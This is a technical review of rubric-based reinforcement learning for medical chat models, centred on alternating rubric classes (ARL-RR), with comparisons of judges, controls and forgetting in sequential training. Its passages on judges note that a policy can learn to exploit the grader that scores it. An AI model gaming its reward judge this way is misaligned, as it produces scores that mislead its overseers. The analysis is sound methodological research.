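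How much money this saves also depends on the judge. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on HealthBench with several judges and recorded the grading costs. Gemma 4 26B, an open model, graded 1,000 responses against their full rubrics for $0.45, with up to three criteria per request. At that price, grading the 64,000 responses in one of Lan and colleagues' epochs would cost about $29. Grading the same number with Claude Opus 4.6, given one criterion per request, would cost about $8,500. Yet an 8B policy trained with Gemma scored 0.45 on their mixed test, while a policy trained with the much more expensive Grok 4.20 scored 0.46. A team with an expensive judge could therefore save more by switching to a cheaper one than by checking fewer criteria.

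### One judge for training and testing

Lan and colleagues also trained the 4B policy with smaller Qwen3 models as judges. By the end of training, these judges gave the policy scores near 0.85, while Qwen3-32B gave it only about 0.63 to 0.66. The gap of about 0.2 is roughly eight times the largest gain from alternation. A policy's score can therefore improve much more under the judge used in training than under a stronger judge.

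The main comparison has no such check, because Qwen3-32B both supplied the rewards and graded the test. Some of alternation's advantage could therefore come from learning more effectively which answers that judge scores highly. A team could test this without further training by having a different judge grade the saved test answers.

Plesner and colleagues' results suggest that Qwen3-32B grades generously. They averaged scores from three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Their 8B policy scored 0.46 after training, while Lan and colleagues' 8B model scored 0.58 before any training. The two studies used different test prompts, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a difference this large is probably due at least partly to the judges.

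A generous or inaccurate judge can still train a good policy. Plesner and colleagues found that the judge that agreed best with the frontier models did not always produce the best policy. Their 8B policy did better with Grok 4.20 as judge than with GPT-OSS-20B, which agreed more closely with the frontier models. Training went much worse when Qwen3-8B was its own judge. It ended up below its untrained score, even though its agreement with the frontier models was respectable, with an F1 score of about 0.76. Agreement is measured on a fixed set of answers, so it doesn't show what a policy will learn to exploit during training.

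### Classes assigned by a model

When a language model assigned the class labels, ARL-RR still beat the weighted sum at every size tested. Lan and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates moderate errors in the labels.

The same result suggests that moving some criteria between classes does little harm, so the classes themselves may not matter much. A random division of each rubric into five parts might do equally well, in which case the benefit would come from training on smaller sets of criteria rather than from focusing on one kind of quality at a time. Lan and colleagues' comparison can't rule this out, because the language model's labels presumably agreed with the experts' for most criteria.

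### The search for a better order

The largest gains came from the search that picks the next class with short trial runs. Lan and colleagues trained the 4B policy for 15 epochs. Without the search, it scored 0.712 on average over five random class orders. With the search, it scored 0.718 when each trial used 10% of the data, 0.738 with 20% and 0.746 with 30%. The search raised the score by as much as 0.034, which is more than alternation gained over fixed weights in the main comparison.

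The search visited each class exactly three times, so it can't have raised the score by giving an important class more training. Either the order of the classes matters a good deal or something else raised the score.

The search may have chosen orders that suited the test. The 4,000 training conversations and 1,000 test conversations make up all of HealthBench, which leaves no separate validation set. Unless Lan and colleagues held back some training conversations, the search compared its trial policies on either the test prompts or prompts from the training set. If it used the test prompts, the final score would be too high, but we can't tell by how much.

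Chance is another possible explanation. The result without the search is an average over five orders, while each result with the search seems to come from a single run. The scores rise steadily with the size of the trials, as expected if larger trials lead to better choices, but this pattern rests on only three runs.

The search also lengthened training by less than a third when its trials ran in parallel. The 15 epochs took 160,000 seconds without the search and 210,000 with trials on 30% of the data. Running the trials one after another would bring the total to about 400,000 seconds, not counting the evaluations. Fifteen epochs with the full rubric would take 555,000 seconds at the speed given above.

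This last figure makes any direct comparison between the searched policy's 0.746 and the fixed-weight policy's 0.690 doubtful. Lan and colleagues write that each of their training tasks took between 24 and 72 hours, which is enough for only about seven epochs with the full rubric. The fixed-weight run was therefore probably shorter than 15 epochs. A fair test of the search would train with fixed weights for the same number of epochs and allow a similar amount of selection, for instance by trying several sets of weights and keeping the best.

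### Why might the weighted sum lose?

Training on the total should help on a test that measures the total, but GRPO doesn't maximise the average total directly. It divides differences in reward within each group by the group's standard deviation, so a prompt whose responses differ by 0.02 can influence the policy as much as one whose responses differ by 0.4. The policies may also have still been improving when training ended, in which case a reward that speeds up learning could lead to a higher test score even if it matches the test less accurately.

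Neither point explains why a model should learn faster with alternation. The smaller variance of the weighted sum doesn't explain it, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which largely cancels that effect.

Implicit reweighting is one candidate. ARL-RR gives every class the same number of epochs, regardless of how many points it carries. The table compares each class's share of the rubric text, a rough stand-in for its share of the points, with its share of the prompts that can provide a signal over one visit to each class. (Both columns use the corrected class counts.)

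| Class | Share of rubric text | Share of usable prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37% | 26% |
| Completeness | 27% | 27% |
| Context awareness | 21% | 21% |
| Communication quality | 12% | 17% |
| Instruction following | 3% | 9% |

If each usable prompt has about the same influence, alternation moves emphasis from accuracy to communication and instruction following. This could raise the total score if the policy can gain those points more easily. But such a gain would conflict with the method's purpose, which is to stop easy criteria from masking failures on critical ones.

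Normalising each class separately is a less likely explanation. It changes the balance between classes only when their scores vary by different amounts, and the class variances that Lan and colleagues measured before training were similar, ranging from 0.16 to 0.20. The largest standard deviation was therefore only 12% above the smallest. The differences could be larger on individual prompts, or later in training when the policy has mastered some classes.

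Better judging doesn't explain much either. The judging prompt that Lan and colleagues published contains a single criterion and asks for a single verdict. If they also used it in training, the judge assessed one criterion at a time with both methods, so training on one class didn't make judging more accurate by giving the judge a shorter list to read.

The remaining explanation is the length of the stages, since the policy can change a great deal before the next class begins. Lan and colleagues plotted three fixed orders and found that learning differed between them. This fits the explanation, though ordinary variation between runs could also produce some of these differences.

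The training settings might also suit one reward better than the other. The learning rate was $10^{-6}$ by default, and the weight on the penalty for drifting from the original model was 0.001. Trying a few learning rates for each method would show whether the weighted sum can match alternating optimisation.

### Four missing controls

ARL-RR differs from the weighted sum in several ways at once. It changes how much each class counts, normalises the classes separately, trains on them in long stages and checks fewer criteria per response. Four further runs would separate these changes:

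| Control | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum with an equal share for each class | Whether the new balance between classes is enough to explain the gain |
| Decoupled normalisation over the same five classes, with equal weights | Whether the policy needs to train on the classes separately at all |
| A random class for each prompt | Whether long stages matter, since judging costs would be about the same |
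| Random criteria from the whole rubric, with the same number of verdicts | Whether semantic classes matter at a given judging cost |

The second control is the most important because, with small updates, alternating between classes has almost the same effect as adding their separately normalised advantages. If decoupled normalisation matched ARL-RR, a team could get the same quality without choosing an order for the classes. It would lose only the saving in judging time, which the third control might preserve.

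*RVPO* provides the closest available evidence on decoupled normalisation. Montero and colleagues trained on medical rubrics with 5 to 17 criteria, used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested on all 5,000 HealthBench conversations. They normalised each criterion separately rather than each class. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five seeds for each run's best checkpoint and for the end of training at step 300.

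| Policy | Weighted sum, best | Decoupled, best | Weighted sum, final | Decoupled, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.179 ± 0.007 | 0.178 ± 0.011 | 0.064 ± 0.043 | 0.111 ± 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.213 ± 0.011 | 0.192 ± 0.006 | 0.035 ± 0.044 | 0.022 ± 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.232 ± 0.006 | 0.207 ± 0.032 | 0.039 ± 0.078 | 0.042 ± 0.084 |

Decoupled normalisation did no better than the weighted sum at the best checkpoints, and it did clearly worse for the 7B model. At the end of training, it did better only for the 3B model. This makes separate normalisation a less likely explanation for ARL-RR's improvement.

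However, the comparison isn't quite fair to decoupled normalisation. Montero and colleagues multiplied each criterion's score by its weight before normalising it. Normalisation then cancelled the weight, so an essential criterion counted for no more than an optional one, whereas the weighted sum kept the weights. A test on HealthBench's five classes that applied the weights after normalisation could give a different result.

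In *RVPO*, the weighted-sum policies lost most of their HealthBench score by step 300 while training on a different set of medical rubrics. Lan and colleagues used the same judge and the same kind of rubric throughout, so their test would be less likely to reveal such a decline. This is another reason to test ARL-RR on other rubrics with another judge.

*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* includes a version that comes close to giving classes equal weight, because it averages the capability channels without extra credit for the weakest one. On 128 science questions, this version scored 48.5, against 54.3 for a simple average of the normalised criteria. It also prompted the policy with hints during training, so the balance between channels may not explain the lower score. The full method, which uses both the hints and the extra credit, scored 55.4, but the extra credit without the hints scored only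 48.4. Each addition alone therefore did worse than the simple average, although the two together did better. This pattern is hard to explain, so the results are only weak evidence about equal class weights.

### No scores for each class

Lan and colleagues report only the total score, but testing whether alternation prevents masked failures requires a separate score for each class. A gain of 0.026 in the total could come from more accurate answers, or from better writing that outweighs a small loss of accuracy.

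Total scores can hide large differences between criteria. When Montero and colleagues trained the 7B model with decoupled normalisation, it averaged 43.1% on communication quality and 12.3% on completeness at its best checkpoints. Their own method replaces the average of the normalised scores with a soft minimum, which gives more influence to the criteria on which a response does worst. It matched or beat the weighted sum's best score at every model size, scoring 0.254 compared with 0.232 for the 14B model. In a single 7B run, it improved accuracy, completeness and context awareness compared with decoupled normalisation, but lost some communication quality and instruction following. A medical team might welcome that trade-off, but couldn't see it from the total score alone.

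Two measures in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* would suit ARL-RR. The first is the score of the policy's weakest capability at the end of training, which was 49.4 with the full method and 47.1 with the simple average of normalised criteria. The second is the smallest change in any capability that was strong at the start. It was +1.4 with the full method and −0.5 with the simple average, so only the full method improved every strong capability. With alternation, this second measure would show whether training on one class had damaged another.

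### Replication

No independent replication of ARL-RR appears to have been published, and no later paper appears to have used it as a baseline. Researchers working on similar problems have compared their methods with others. The baselines in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* include RuscaRL, which shows parts of the rubric to the policy as it writes a response, and a method in which a teacher model sees the rubric. *RuACT* (2026) also compares against RuscaRL, and against a reweighting control inspired by POW3R that raises a criterion's weight by up to 50% when half the responses meet it. Montero and colleagues compared their method with weighted sums, decoupled normalisation and a single rating for the whole rubric.

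Lan and colleagues say that relying on HealthBench is a limitation, which they attribute to the shortage of public datasets with detailed rubrics written by people. They plan to release their complete code before publication. HealthBench is public, so another group could already run the controls, though it would have to work out some details, such as how to score a class that contains only penalties.

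## Order and forgetting when objectives are trained in sequence

While a policy trains on completeness, it can lose some of the accuracy it learned earlier. Researchers call a severe loss catastrophic forgetting. Lan and colleagues don't report class scores after each stage, so we can't tell from their results how much their policies forgot. Other studies have measured forgetting directly, but their objectives only partly resemble rubric classes.

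### Two preferences in a row

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two objectives in sequence. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They took the pairs from four public datasets and tried both orders of the objectives for each.

After each stage, the model was tested on both objectives using pairs held back from training. Accuracy is the share of pairs for which the trained model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change.

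| Dataset | Order | First objective, after stage 1 | First objective, after stage 2 | Second objective, after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% | 57.8% |
| | Helpful, harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% | 59.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% | 59.8% |
| | Coherence, verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% | 83.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% | 58.7% |
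| | Helpful, harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% | 95.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | 86.0% |
| | Honesty, instruction following | 82.4% | 84.1% | 87.9% |

In five of the eight runs, the objective trained first lost between a sixth and two-thirds of its gain during the second stage. Harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF stayed about the same, and each UltraFeedback objective kept improving while the model trained on the other.

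The compatibility of the objectives explains much of this difference. Training on instruction following alone raised honesty accuracy to 84.3%, while training on harmlessness in HH-RLHF lowered helpfulness accuracy to 38.1%. The strength of the training signal also seems to matter. PKU-SafeRLHF's harmlessness stage widened the average gap between preferred and rejected answers about 15 times as much as HH-RLHF's did, and its effect persisted through the next stage.

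The averages also combine gains and losses on individual pairs. When the model was trained on HH-RLHF for helpfulness and then for harmlessness, 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs improved even though the average fell. The largest losses were on pairs where the model had most strongly favoured the better answer.

Verbosity and coherence are qualities of a single answer, much like rubric classes. But DPO trains on fixed answers instead of the policy's own, and each model was trained on each objective only once. The tests also used fixed answers, so they don't show how much the models' own answers changed.

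### Five domains in a row

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA used reinforcement learning on one domain at a time. The first stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), used a reward model trained on preferences. Instruction following, mathematics, programming and software repair came next. The table shows the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model after each stage. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as word limits, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

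| After | Arena-Hard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 |
| RLHF | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 |
| Programming | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 |
| Software repair | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 |

All four scores finished within 2.2 points of their peaks. Only IFEval dropped sharply along the way, losing 20.7 points during RLHF and recovering in the next stage. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the similarity between RLHF and IFEval prompts, and to a reward model that favoured qualities at odds with strict instructions.

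They give four reasons why forgetting was otherwise mild:

- The policy learns from its own responses, so useful old behaviour keeps appearing in training.
- Reinforcement learning raises expected reward instead of forcing the model to reproduce exact answers.
- The domains' rewards overlap, since all of them favour better and more accurate responses.
- The domains have mostly different prompts, and general skills come before specialised ones.

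The first two reasons also apply to ARL-RR, and the third probably applies in part. The fourth doesn't, because ARL-RR reuses the same conversations in every stage. Wang and colleagues warn that forgetting can still occur when rewards conflict on similar prompts, for example if one stage rewards concise answers and another rewards detail. Communication and completeness could conflict in this way.

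Wang and colleagues report much worse results when they trained instruction following before RLHF, but give no scores. Yet the successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), puts instruction following first and RLHF later. It also trains tool use, scientific reasoning and response format together, and adds a distillation stage to limit the loss of earlier skills. A good order therefore seems to depend on the rest of the training process.

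### Sequence and mixture compared

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, compared sequential and joint training. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base on two sets of three domains, with 5,000 problems per domain. For each set, they trained on the domains in all six possible orders and, in a separate run, on all three mixed together. The table shows average accuracy over the three domains.

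| Training | Mathematics, science, logic | Mathematics, science, puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Best order | 69.3% | 47.0% |
| Mean of all six orders | 63.8% | 44.3% |
| Worst order | 56.3% | 41.4% |
| Mixed | 71.9% | 47.7% |

(The paper gives 69.99% for the best order in the first set, but the three scores it lists average 69.3%.)

Mixing beat the best of the six orders by a small margin, especially in the second set, and beat a randomly chosen order by a much larger one. One could identify the best order only after testing all six. Mathematics was an exception, where the best order reached 84.0% and mixing reached 80.4%.

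All three orders with mathematics before science beat the other three in both sets. In earlier experiments with pairs of domains, training on mathematics after science lowered science accuracy from 38.3% to 25.4%, while training on mathematics first raised it to 40.8%. Testing pairs may therefore rule out bad orders with little compute. Five rubric classes would require tests of 20 ordered pairs. *Omni-Thinker* (2025) also reports less forgetting when it orders tasks by backward transfer, the effect of later training on an earlier task.

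Cai, Liang and colleagues found a less clear advantage for mixing in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026). They trained on mathematics and chat, using the same total number of steps for each method. Each cell gives the mathematics score, then the chat score.

| Model | Mathematics, then chat | Chat, then mathematics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.0 / 38.3 | 60.4 / 41.0 | 58.9 / 38.0 |
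| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 / 31.0 | 36.0 / −0.1 | 34.1 / 23.4 |

For Qwen, either order slightly beat mixing on both domains. For Llama, when chat came first, its score collapsed during the mathematics stage. Cai and colleagues generally recommend training on chat first, but their Llama results contradict this. *Omni-Thinker* recommends the opposite, moving from structured tasks to open-ended ones.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues also trained a model in stages to balance conflicting objectives, starting with strict constraints and moving on to open-ended tasks. Their method closely parallels ARL-RR because the rewards come from rubrics, but their comparison with the untrained model doesn't isolate the effect of the stages.

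Neither of the two direct comparisons includes a run that switches domains after every batch, so they can't show whether the problem comes from training on one objective at a time or from training on each one for too long before switching.

### How later training undoes earlier gains

If each step is small, the change in an earlier objective $J_1$ during a later stage is approximately

$$\sum_t \nabla J_1(\theta_t) \cdot \Delta\theta_t,$$

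where $\Delta\theta_t$ is the change in the parameters at step $t$. A step that conflicts with the gradient of $J_1$ makes a negative contribution. Gradient projection could remove the conflict, but it needs the gradient of $J_1$, and a stage that checks only one class doesn't provide it.

Bhandari and colleagues compared the gradients of the two objectives during the second stage and found almost no conflict. The average cosine similarity was between −0.007 and 0.028 in all eight runs, so they doubt that direct opposition is the main cause of forgetting. Strong opposition does seem unlikely, but weak opposition can add up over many steps, and noise in the estimated gradients pulls the measured similarity towards zero. Each run also had only five to eight measurements. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) adds that the alignment of two gradients at one point doesn't reliably predict the damage from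 the next update.

An earlier stage can also make later learning harder, which Cai and colleagues call rigidity. When Qwen trained on mathematics before chat, its chat score was 9.6 points lower than when it trained on chat alone. When it trained on chat first, its mathematics score was only 1.3 points lower than with mathematics alone. Training on mathematics made the model's responses less varied, so GRPO had fewer differences between them to learn from. A rubric class that rewards one fixed template could have the same effect.

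### What the KL penalty protects

GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model is usually based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, point out that the penalty is calculated on the current task, so it doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its other skills. This is less of a problem for ARL-RR because all its stages use the same conversations.

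The choice of reference model matters more. Suppose a stage maximises the expected class reward $R_m$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy for a prompt is then

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(R_m(y)/\beta\big).$$

If the reference is always the original model, this policy depends only on the current class, and a stage run to this optimum would erase everything the policy had learned from the other classes. If the reference is instead the policy from the end of the previous stage, the rewards add in the exponent, so one pass through all the classes would give the same policy as joint training on the sum of their rewards, whatever the order.

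In the four-response example, suppose each response starts with a probability of 25% and $\beta$ is 0.5. An accuracy stage that reaches its optimum raises the probability of the accurate answer, y1, to 71%. A completeness stage then lowers y1's probability to 6% if it uses the original reference, but only to 32% if it uses the updated one.

These are limiting cases, because real stages usually stop well before the optimum and GRPO's normalisation changes the objective. Lan and colleagues' penalty is also weak. Updating the reference may help, but it isn't sufficient, since Bhandari and colleagues updated it after the first stage and still found forgetting. It isn't always necessary either, since Wang and colleagues used no KL penalty and the model retained most skills.

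### Stage length and repeated visits

Shorter stages make the order less important. If two classes alternate every $n$ small steps, reversing their order changes the parameters by an amount proportional to $n^2$ in each cycle. A run of fixed length has a number of cycles proportional to $1/n$, so the total effect of order is proportional to $n$. Switching after every batch instead of every 125 batches would reduce this effect by a factor of about 125, though the estimate is only rough for stages as long as ARL-RR's.

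Fixed-length stages also don't adjust for how quickly the policy learns each class. Phan and colleagues found that some rewards converged up to three times as fast as others, and that a reward for correct formatting levelled off after about 50 steps. Further training on such a reward teaches the policy little and gives it more time to lose other skills. Longer stages don't reliably help. When Cai and colleagues doubled the number of steps, training on mathematics and then chat gave better results, but the opposite order did worse on both domains.

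Unlike the single-pass experiments, ARL-RR returns to each class, so it can repair some forgetting. Suppose five classes start with a score of 0 out of 1. Each stage trains one class, closing half the gap between its score and 1 and cutting every other class's score by 10%. After one pass, the class trained first scores 0.33 and the one trained last scores 0.50. After many passes in the same order, they score 0.49 and 0.74, so the first class still finishes about a third below the last. The choice of final stage would therefore matter even in a long run.

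Another solution is to keep the other objectives in the reward, as *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* does. In Phan and colleagues' experiments, training a vision-language model only on mathematics lowered its perception score by 7%. When they mixed general data into training and adapted the weights of the objectives, performance rose 2% above the original model's. Wang and colleagues did something similar in the instruction-following stage of training their dedicated reasoning models, where a response that met the constraints also earned credit from the reward model used in RLHF.

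ARL-RR would lose some of its savings if it checked every class in every stage. It could instead check the full rubric on a random tenth of the prompts, which would keep most of the savings and give the policy some reward for maintaining its earlier gains.

### When sequence is worth the risk

Sequential training has practical advantages when the domains are very different. Checking mathematics answers is much faster than running code, so with separate stages, slow code tests don't delay mathematics training. Separate stages also let Wang and colleagues choose different response lengths and sampling temperatures for each domain. Rubric classes gain little in these ways because they share the same prompts, responses and judge. For them, the main saving is that the judge has fewer criteria to check.

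Joint training has drawbacks too. In *One Step, One Lead*, a Qwen3-4B model trained on four domains together did worse in mathematics, chat and instruction following than models trained on each alone. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports that joint GRPO on three rewards required a fragile search for the right balance. The team would have had to repeat that search whenever it added a capability, so it trained separate models and merged their parameters instead. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes this approach and mixed training as the two usual alternatives. Merging isn't reliable either. When Cai and colleagues averaged the parameters of their Qwen models, the chat score was 6.9, compared with 38.0 for mixed training.

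Joint training is safer when improving one rubric class tends to harm another, or when the team doesn't have the resources to test different orders. Sequential training is more attractive when the classes support each other and judging is expensive. A team can check whether classes help or harm each other by training briefly on each one and scoring all of them afterwards. If the short run on completeness lowers accuracy, a whole epoch on completeness alone is a bad idea.
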